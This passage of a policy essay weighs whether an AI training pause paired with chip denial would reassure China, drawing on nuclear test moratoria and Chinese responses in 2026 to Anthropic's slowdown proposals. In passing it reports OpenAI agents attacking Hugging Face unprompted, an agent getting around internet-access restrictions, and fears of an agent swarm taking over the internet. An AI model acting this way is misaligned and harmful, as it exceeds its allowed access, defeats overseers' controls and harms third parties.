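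Yet the Soviet announcement helped bring about an American halt. Experts from both sides met that summer and concluded that a system for detecting tests was technically feasible. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year once talks on a ban began. The United States stopped on 31 October, seven months after it had questioned the Soviet halt, with a test series of its own unfinished. When the Soviet Union went on testing into November, Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension anyway. American officials still didn't trust Soviet motives. Public opinion probably had more influence, since the Washington Post had written that the announcement left the United States in "an extremely ugly position".

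Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in July 1985, announcing a halt to nuclear tests. American officials claimed that the Soviet Union wanted a rest after a run of tests, and Moscow answered that it had interrupted an unfinished programme. When President Reagan was asked whether he would accept a total ban at the end of the year, he said that a halt would be fine "when we've completed ours", according to The Press' *Reagan not ready yet* (1985), so he too wanted to stop at a convenient moment.

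Time called the Soviet test freeze "rather self-serving", but reported that the Reagan administration suddenly began listening in December, when Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if both countries stopped testing. In a statement on 19 December, the White House still asked for talks on verification and repeated its invitation to Soviet experts to measure an American test (Reagan Library, 1985).

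American officials questioned Gorbachev's motives as he kept extending the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. FBIS (1986), an American government analysis of Soviet media, judged that the extension of August 1986 was designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Matlock (1986) argued in a draft reply, *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, that Soviet talk of a more peaceful world rang hollow while the war in Afghanistan continued. A rival could likewise doubt the sincerity of a training pause by states that were still denying it chips.

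The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", which was the simplest reason for the US refusal to join. Washington wanted to keep testing, so better Soviet timing would probably not have changed its answer. A government that doesn't want to match a pause has a motive to call it tactical, so some of what Beijing might say about a coalition pause would need discounting.

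A state can best answer the complaint about timing by halting for a long time. If it stops after finishing a series of tests, it has little to test for some months, but after a year it has usually given up tests it wanted. The Soviet halt lasted more than a year and a half, until February 1987, while the Americans went on testing. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in December 1986 the Soviet government claimed to have made "serious sacrifices" and said it would end the moratorium after the next American test.

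AI companies also work in cycles, so a coalition that paused just after its companies had released new models would invite Eisenhower's question. The coalition could answer it on the first day by stopping a large training run halfway, as the United States did with its unfinished tests in 1958.

### Keeping what the members already have

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and control would come later.

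Both positions had a sound argument. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, a country that cheated could have been the only one with any. But if control had come first, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Even after destroying their bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Another obstacle was that Stalin was already trying to build a bomb and had little wish to admit inspectors.

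Pakistan has made a similar complaint about a proposed treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It objects partly out of anger over India's nuclear trade deal, mentioned earlier, and partly because of existing stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) quotes Ambassador Zamir Akram's objection that India had the larger stockpile and that a treaty covering only future production would "freeze the discriminatory status quo". In a paper for the Conference on Disarmament, Pakistan pointed out that the strongest supporters of a cut-off had stocks far above their needs and had already stopped production. In 2025 Pakistan described such proposals as "cost-free" for the states that make them.

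Pakistan has an obvious interest in producing more material, but its reasoning is sound. A state that has stopped producing because it has enough gives up almost nothing by promising not to start again, so the promise is poor evidence of goodwill. A cut-off would still keep the larger stocks from growing.

Pakistan's complaint applies differently to a paused coalition's stock of models and its stock of chips. It is fairly weak for models, because a rival can catch up with a model that no longer improves. The excluded power also has not signed anything that stops it from trying, whereas Pakistan would be accepting a permanent limit on its production.

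The objection is much stronger for chips, because the denying states would keep the chips they had and go on buying more while restricting the rival's supply. The closest nuclear equivalent would be a treaty that restricted Pakistan's production but not India's.

### Research that continues during the pause

When Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium in August 1986, he argued that nobody could upgrade nuclear weapons without tests. Ten years later, India rejected a test ban because it thought the nuclear powers could still upgrade their weapons without testing.

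India supported the 1993 UN resolution calling for negotiations on a nuclear test ban, according to NIAS's *India and the CTBT negotiations*. The resulting draft prohibited only explosions. India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the treaty would also cover computer simulation and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. In June 1996 the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, complained that the treaty's scope was still too narrow, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). In August another Indian delegate said that the treaty should end all development of nuclear weapons, with or without explosions, according to a United Nations (1996) record.

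Data from past tests made the permitted methods more useful. The five nuclear powers could check their simulations against data from some 2,000 explosions, while India had data from one. Allowing every state to simulate therefore favoured those that had tested the most.

RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its own nuclear option. India's tests in 1998 suggest he was right about the option, but his charge doesn't answer the technical complaint. The Acronym Institute quoted a better answer, that the ban would still fend off new weapons, including designs that depend on small nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers could refine old designs but would struggle to develop radically different ones.

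More work might continue during an AI pause. Companies first pre-train a model on a large body of text, then improve it in post-training with specialised data and rewards. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent. A pause that banned only new pre-training would let most of this work continue. Beijing would have good reason to call that a trick, so the ban would also have to cover post-training of frontier models.

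Even a well-drafted ban on frontier training would allow small experiments, and the members could still use their existing models to do research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

The coalition could reply, as defenders of the test ban did, that the most important step is still prohibited. Researchers may find a better method in small experiments, but they still need a large training run to turn it into a more capable model. This reply is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because the test ban was meant to be permanent. When a pause ends, the members can apply everything they have learned to their first new training run, so the pause would delay some of the gains from their research rather than prevent them.

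### Starting again

The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning. The following month it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The tests must have taken months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were working on them while their government still observed the halt. No treaty prohibited this, and Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume.

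The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went almost three years without a nuclear test before the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and resuming could not recover the lost time. Less than two years later, the three signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. A coalition that paused AI training for a year and then restarted would likewise have lost a year of training, whatever its motive.

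American AI companies have a shorter record of promising to stop. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

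Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word when it dropped its pledge, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic announced the change openly. But the change log in a later edition of the policy lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, four of them after the pledge was dropped. If a company can rewrite its own promise at any time, only concern for its reputation holds it to that promise.

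The executive's reason should worry Beijing more than the revisions themselves. A company that drops a promise when competitors advance will keep it only while it feels comfortably ahead. A coalition pause would give the excluded power a chance to advance, so coalition governments could soon have the same reason to end the pause.

OpenAI stopped some training in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

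OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that American companies will give up time because they fear their own systems, since hardly anyone could think they were meant to hold back China. But the company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. Beijing can also infer little from a willingness to lose two weeks about whether a coalition would lose a year while its rival caught up.

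### How much lead a pause puts at risk

Whether a pause threatens the coalition's position depends on its lead in months (L), the length of the pause in months (P), and the rival's pace under chip denial as a fraction of the coalition's normal pace (r). During the pause, the coalition stands still and the rival gains r × P months. The rival overtakes the coalition if r × P is greater than L, so the break-even pace is L ÷ P.

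Suppose the members lead the rival by 4 months and pause for 12. The rival draws level by the end of the pause if it advances at one third of the members' normal pace. If chip denial holds the rival to a quarter of that normal pace, the rival gains 3 months and is still 1 month behind when the pause ends. At half the normal pace, it gains 6 months and finishes 2 months ahead.

A coalition that cared only about staying ahead could therefore pause for a year and still be ahead, as long as chip denial kept the rival below a third of its normal pace. The more denial slows the rival, the less the coalition risks by pausing, so the pause is weaker evidence of its motives.

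That conclusion needs a qualification, because some dominance-seekers want as large a lead as possible. If denial slows the rival to 25 percent of the members' normal pace, a year of denial alone would increase the members' lead from 4 months to 13, while adding a year-long pause would reduce it to 1. At 50 percent, denial alone would increase the lead to 10 months, while adding the pause would put the rival 2 months ahead. In both cases the pause makes the lead smaller by 12 months, the length of the pause. However well denial works, a state that wanted the largest possible lead would give up a lot of it by pausing for long.

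What Beijing should infer from a pause thus depends on what it thinks Washington wants. The people Qian spoke to seemed to think a larger lead was always better, and a long pause by a government that thought so would be strong evidence that something else had come to matter more. Amodei's proposal would be weaker evidence. He wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead, and he wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An official in Beijing could fairly conclude that the restraint would end once it began to reduce either. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, makes a related criticism, that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

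The 4-month lead in the example is at the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. Late that year, 80,000 Hours put the gap at 6.5 months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate of 3 to 6 months and reported that tighter rules on rented chips and on copying from American models could widen the gap to 9 months.

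The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind on benchmark scores in October. But a 3 percent difference in scores can't be converted directly into a lead in months, and models may score close together near the top of the scale however much their abilities differ. Only three of the top 15 models on the same ranking were Chinese.

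| Lead at the start | Break-even pace, 6-month pause | Break-even pace, 12-month pause | Break-even pace, 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 6.5 months | Above 100% | 54% | 27% |
| 9 months | Above 100% | 75% | 38% |

Where the table gives a figure above 100 percent, the rival would not catch up even at the members' full normal pace. At half that pace, the rival would end a 12-month pause half a month behind if the members' lead were six and a half months, but two months ahead if the lead were four. The current estimates are too far apart to show which would happen.

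Nobody has measured r either. The gap has not grown steadily since 2023, so Chinese companies have roughly kept up with American ones under controls that let some chips through. If they could keep that pace after a halt, the coalition would lose any lead shorter than a year during a year-long pause. Stricter denial might slow them a great deal. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had postponed releases for lack of chips.

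The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps the same pace after the leader stops, but ChinaTalk's point that Chinese laboratories learn from American ones suggests the rival would slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long AI restraint can last, separates a follower's own research from diffusion, the part of the gap it closes by learning from the leader.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. A rival trails the coalition by 6.5 months and has been matching its pace, with half of that pace coming from diffusion. Each month, the rival's own research brings half a month of progress, and diffusion closes a thirteenth of the remaining gap. If the coalition halts, the rival needs about 9 months to catch up, compared with 6.5 if all its progress came from its own research. If denial then halves the rival's own research,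 catching up takes about 14 months, so the coalition is still slightly ahead when a 12-month pause ends.

The coalition could also enlarge its lead before pausing. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the company's view that closing the gaps in chip controls, together with other measures, could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Astral Codex Ten estimated that ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. A coalition that far ahead could pause for a year without risk of being overtaken, even if its rival kept training at full pace. If the coalition tightened chip denial before pausing, Beijing would have good reason to think it had waited until pausing was safe.

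### Making the pause harder to dismiss

The coalition could also limit its chips, either by putting new AI chips into sealed storage during the pause or by capping the computing power that members use for AI research. Storage would address the complaint about retained stock and stop members from preparing a larger training run for when the pause ended. A cap would reduce the research that continues during the pause, though inspectors would find it hard to check. Both measures would cost far more than a halt in training, since companies want new chips to serve customers. That expense would help make the limits convincing, because a coalition that only wanted a rest between generations of models probably wouldn't pay it.

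Restricting existing models would be harder to justify. Members could stop using their best models for AI research with little harm to the public, but withdrawing them from hospitals and businesses would hurt many people and might do little more to persuade Beijing.

A fixed term would make the pause easier to justify at home and would tell Beijing when to expect training to resume. It could also look calculated, because Beijing can work out as well as Washington how much of the lead would survive. If the lead were 6.5 months and the rival moved at half pace, a 12-month term would end one month before the rival drew level. With a 24-month term, the rival would draw level before the end at any pace above 27 percent. Renewing a shorter term would have a similar effect, and each renewal would be a harder decision as the rival got closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that in every variant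 where the leader starts with time to spare, it has less two years later, which is another reason to begin early.

Published conditions for resuming would reveal the motive more directly than the length of the pause would. If the members said they would restart when a Chinese model came within two months of theirs, they would admit that the pause depended on their lead. A safety condition, such as requiring that outside evaluators can reliably detect a model that evades its controls, would fit the stated fear of AI better. Someone other than the companies would have to judge whether they had met it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this would leave the decision with the company.

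Few governments would accept a pause that they could not end if a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, so the pause would probably include an exit clause. Beijing need not take that as proof of bad faith. The 1963 test ban treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but the member must give three months' notice. A similar notice period would at least protect Beijing from a sudden resumption like the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in September 1961.

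Neither the test moratorium nor Anthropic's pledge carried a penalty for breaking it, beyond the anger of other governments or the public. A coalition could create one by handing AI chips to a neutral country, which would release them to the excluded power if any member resumed training without notice. The penalty would take effect without action by an American court or Congress, and it would compensate the state that had reason to feel cheated. The members would dislike rewarding their rival for catching a violation. Beijing might also be tempted to invent violations, so the neutral country would need inspectors whom both sides trusted.

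## How China answered the American slowdown proposals of 2026

No coalition has tried the measures described above. The closest case is a proposal that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in September 2026. He called on AI companies to slow down, and in the same essay he asked Washington to keep denying China chips. Chinese officials and commentators had been responding to chip denial for years. This proposal paired it with restraint, so a milder response than before would be some evidence that restraint makes chip denial seem less hostile.

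### A slowdown and chip denial in one essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI was starting to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two, he thought they could make a serious failure much less likely.

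Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting model training.

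Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Amodei as asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

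Amodei stated both his fear of AI and his wish for an American lead, so his Chinese readers had no need to infer either.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his call over the weekend. On Monday, within two days of the proposal's publication, President Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

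### Who replied, and to what

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told a regular press briefing that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper sound global governance of AI. He called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In that account he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown and did not mention chips.

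Two harsher official statements also circulated as replies to Amodei, although one certainly wasn't a reply and the other probably wasn't. Stan presents the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But the ministry made that statement on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. It was answering an advisory in which three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) explains.

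The other statement is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which the magazine *China Cyberspace* posted online on 13 September. The Insider, relaying the Washington Post, reports that Chen linked the slowdown initiative directly to American export restrictions. However, the long extracts in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) do not mention a slowdown. The article is also printed in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, according to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026), so Chen probably wrote it before Amodei published anything.

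| Speaker | Date | Reply to Amodei? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry | 9 September | No | The United States wants to monopolise computing power |
| Chen Yixin | 13 September | Probably not | Foreign AI threatens China, and other states restrict its access to technology |
| Global Times editorial | 13 September | Yes | The plan is meant to contain China |
| Xiang Ligang, Xiao Qian and Liu Shaoshan | 13 September | Yes | Amodei wants a wider American lead and has commercial motives |
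| Foreign ministry | 14 September | Yes | Fear-mongering and confrontation harm cooperation |
| Ma Jihua, Li Yong and Zhou Mi | 16 September | Yes | American companies won't really slow down, and the debate serves American dominance |

Most of the direct reaction therefore came from one state-run newspaper and the experts it chose to interview. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times reports that the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to curb China through technological barriers, uphold American hegemony and exclude China from the global governance of AI. The newspaper also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, using Amodei's concern about safety to argue against his own policy on China.

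### What the critics objected to

The critics made three complaints, and a pause would affect each of them differently.

Some Chinese writers objected to chip denial itself. The fourth of six AI risks Chen lists is that certain countries use their existing advantages to restrict others in the name of national security, through company blacklists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed ecosystems. Xiang, a telecoms commentator, also attacked the proposed restrictions on chips, computing power and models. A halt in American training would not address any of these objections.

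Xiang thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while openly seeking a wider lead over it. The two aims don't contradict each other, but seeking a wider lead does make cooperation harder to obtain. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and Amodei was proposing to widen the gap before asking for a deal.

A pause could answer some of this complaint, but only weakly if the members' leaders kept saying that they wanted to widen the lead.

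The remaining complaint was that the slowdown was insincere. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Ma, another telecoms commentator, as saying that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants its rivals to ease off while it carries on. Rousseau's stag hunters reason the same way when each suspects the others of planning to abandon the hunt. An inspected halt that Beijing believed in would prove Ma's prediction wrong.

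Some critics attributed the proposals to commercial motives. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from describing AI as dangerous. Once people believe the technology will decide national security, he argued, its makers become "strategic infrastructure" and their valuations rise. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

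An inspected halt would fit Xiao's explanation badly, because Chinese companies could use the time to catch up with Anthropic and take its customers. It would fit Li's rather well, since a company disappointed with its returns might welcome a rest that also bound its competitors. Liu Shaoshan might say that a government-ordered halt was the best advertisement a frontier company could have. To answer Li and Liu, the coalition would need an expensive measure that an industry wanting a rest wouldn't choose, such as putting new chips into storage.

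### Chinese support for joint restraint

Some of the same experts wanted more cooperation on safety. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that Xiang stressed communication and a consensus on safety among the major AI powers, and that Liu Shaoshan wanted humans to keep control of AI development. Liu also told the Global Times that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said no country could handle AI's challenges alone.

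These remarks show that a Chinese expert can condemn the American proposal and still take the dangers of AI seriously, but none of them amounts to a request that both countries slow down. For a coalition pause to win credit in Beijing, people there would also have to believe that slower training is a sensible response to the danger and that the coalition had chosen it for that reason.

On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek on the low-level programs that let AI chips calculate efficiently, published an essay on his personal blog explaining why he keeps racing. Zhang (2026) translates long passages of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his best work within six months to a year, and he regrets losing the craft. He still felt he had no choice but to join the arms race, because if he slacked off, he wrote, "other companies' models would develop all the same"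 and would end his career anyway.

A verified American halt would weaken that reasoning, although he would still face competition from other Chinese companies. It would do less to ease his other worry, about who controls the technology, because American companies would still own the best existing models during a pause. He wants the most advanced AI supplied to everyone openly and cheaply, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He is only one employee, and he worried that his post might not get past the censors, but it suggests that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond official spokesmen.

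### Chip denial with and without the slowdown

The September reaction is hard to interpret without knowing how Chinese commentators responded when nobody was offering restraint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, provides that comparison. It argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and that access to chips mattered most. It called for tighter limits on China and, according to Chinese reporting, offered no dialogue in return.

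Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized Anthropic for seeking tougher measures to slow China's AI instead of cooperation. In September Ma and Li also blamed American anxiety. On 9 September the commerce ministry accused Washington of pursuing hegemony and a monopoly over computing power, and four days later the Global Times editorial made nearly the same charge against Amodei. Adding a slowdown proposal had not visibly softened the criticism.

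In June, Anthropic called on the world's major AI laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The Fudan centre mainly suspected a financial motive, and it was not persuaded that Anthropic was acting only out of fear, even though the call applied to every laboratory, including Anthropic's own.

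| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | A Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Tighter chip denial and a lasting American lead | Ill-timed and driven by anxiety |
| June | A slowdown or temporary pause by the world's major laboratories | Suspiciously close to a share sale |
| September | A slowdown, tighter chip denial and a wider American lead | Containment of China, and hypocrisy |

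The slowdown proposals may have helped provoke the charge of hypocrisy. In May Anthropic said openly that it wanted the United States to stay ahead. In September Amodei said that AI was advancing too fast for anyone's safety, but he planned to continue training and keep China behind, and the Global Times called this "hypocritical and short-sighted". Modest restraint may therefore make chip denial look worse, because it gives the rival a principle by which to judge the states that deny it chips.

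These comparisons are rough because the outlets and authors differ, and relations had soured over the distillation charges just before the September essay. All three cases also involve Anthropic, so a reader who had disliked its paper in May would approach its later proposals with suspicion.

The experts in Qi's Global Times report treated the companies' calls to slow down and American politicians' refusal to slow down as two versions of the same effort to contain China. If a newspaper describes both a policy and its opposite as containment, its coverage is also very weak evidence of how the two policies differ. Global Times would probably describe an inspected pause as containment too, whatever China's leaders thought of it.

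### Statements made before a negotiation

At the time, American and Chinese officials were due to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, before Trump met Xi Jinping on the 24th, so both governments had reason to word their public statements with the negotiations in mind.

Some of the bargaining had begun before Amodei's essay. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set conditions for "substantive" discussions. Washington would have to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the clearest Chinese statement in the episode supporting the premise about common rules, because it shows that someone close to the state thought restraint inside American companies was worth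 demanding and wanted proof of it.

The demand is for much less than a pause. It concerns the conditions for holding talks and does not imply that China would accept chip denial once American companies were under audit. Embedded evaluators would only partly satisfy it, because Amodei committed only Anthropic to admitting them in his essay, and they would not report to Beijing. The published replies to Amodei were mostly about chips and motives, with little about the evaluators.

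Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said China was willing to hold constructive discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, but would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* includes more of the statement, with a complaint that American companies' user agreements have overly broad geographic restrictions. The ministry evidently wanted easier access to American technology and fewer penalties for Chinese companies, but it did not ask American laboratories to train less.

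Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought Chen's article drew a red line before the talks. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, relaying the New York Times, reports his view that Beijing was approaching AI safety as a contest with an adversary rather than a shared humanitarian task. He took the article to mean that China would never compromise its political security or its control over data for an international safety agreement. If he is right, inspections inside China would be an obstacle to the offer of membership, even if Beijing believed the members had stopped training.

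Chen's article also gives Beijing a reason to welcome a halt. He writes that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and automates both attack and defence, which he considers a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. A pause would reduce this danger, one of his six risks, by delaying more powerful successors to those models. It would still leave the existing models in use and the technology controls he also condemns in place.

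Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wants China to respond to the AI risks he describes by strengthening its research on chips and other core technologies. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he also wants deeper international cooperation. With those priorities, he could be relieved by an American pause and still use the time to catch up.

A Chinese leader who was relieved by American restraint might not admit it. If Chinese officials said before a summit that the restraint reassured them, American negotiators could ask for something in return. The officials lose nothing by calling it worthless, and may get a better offer. Hostile official statements are therefore poor evidence of what leaders think in private.

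A hostile response from China is weak evidence that a slowdown has failed to reassure its leaders privately, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an outside analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leaders have been reassured. If reassured leaders would still allow a hostile response 90 percent of the time, and leaders who were not reassured would allow one 98 percent of the time, a hostile response should lower the analyst's estimate only to 28 percent. A warm response would be much more informative, because reassured leaders would be five times as likely to allow one.

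China could therefore view the slowdown more favourably than its statements suggest, but the statements are not evidence that it does. Guo's mild wording on 14 September left room for talks, as one would expect ten days before a summit. He was also answering a question about a private citizen's essay, while the commerce ministry was answering an accusation from three government agencies. His milder tone need not mean that China gave any credit for the promised slowdown.

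### From the September summit to the November rule

The summit did produce an agreement on AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. China agreed while the chip controls were still in force and the American president was rejecting a slowdown. The denying side evidently doesn't always have to stop training before a rival will cooperate on a shared danger.

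An incident channel lets the two governments warn each other about an accident without giving up any chips or accepting a limit on training. China's willingness to join it is therefore almost no evidence that it considered the chip controls less hostile than before.

In November Amodei published a second essay, outlining American legislation. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people in control, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He applauded the new hotline with China but again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

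He also restated the international step of his plan. In September he had written about coordinating with authoritarian governments in general. In the second essay he wrote about coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". After two months of Chinese criticism, he still offered nothing on chips. Someone in Beijing who had called the first essay containment would have found little in the second to change that view.

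American policy moved in the same direction that month, when Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on such access in September, though there is no evidence that he influenced the rule. By the end of November, the government had adopted one of the restrictions on China that he had requested, but his proposed speed limits for American companies were still only an outline for a law.

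The order of events matters to the argument about motive. Beijing had heard a proposal for restraint at home and chip denial abroad, and had then watched Washington act on the denial. A future coalition would face Chinese officials who remember this. It could reduce their suspicion by halting its own training before, or at least on the same day as, any new chip restriction takes effect.

### How far this was from an inspected pause

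Chinese commentators interpreted chip denial paired with a promised slowdown as containment. Their reaction is evidence against the idea that almost any gesture of restraint will make denial seem less hostile. It is much weaker evidence about an inspected pause, which would have differed from Amodei's plan in nearly every respect except the denial.

| Feature | Amodei's September proposal | Denial with an inspected coalition pause |
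|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Continues at a slower pace | Stops for a period |
| Who makes the commitment | One company at first, with others invited to follow | The governments of the coalition |
| What outsiders could check | Reports from evaluators inside companies | Whether large training runs have stopped, if Beijing gets the findings |
| Stated aim towards China | To slow it down and widen the American lead | Not fixed by the policy |
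| Chips for China | Denied | Denied |

The last row shows why part of the Chinese response would probably be the same if the coalition halted its own training. The commerce ministry had accused Washington of monopolising computing power three days before Amodei's essay appeared, and Chen had probably written his complaint about technology controls by then too. A halt would not resolve either complaint. China's response to the stated aim of widening the lead is harder to apply to a halt, because a coalition wouldn't have to announce that aim. Ma's forecast that no company will slow down is the part of the response that an inspected halt would test most directly.

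Beijing also had no state whose sincerity it could judge. When Amodei promised restraint, he could commit only Anthropic, and the president, who controlled chip exports, rejected the idea two days later. Since the American government had refused to make the promise, Chinese officials had no reason to revise their view of American intentions. In a coalition pause, the same governments would at least decide both whether to pause training and whether to deny chips.

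Those governments could leave out the sentence about widening America's lead, which Xiang had used to point out a contradiction. They would find it harder to keep the idea out of congressional hearings and campaign speeches, which people in Beijing also read.
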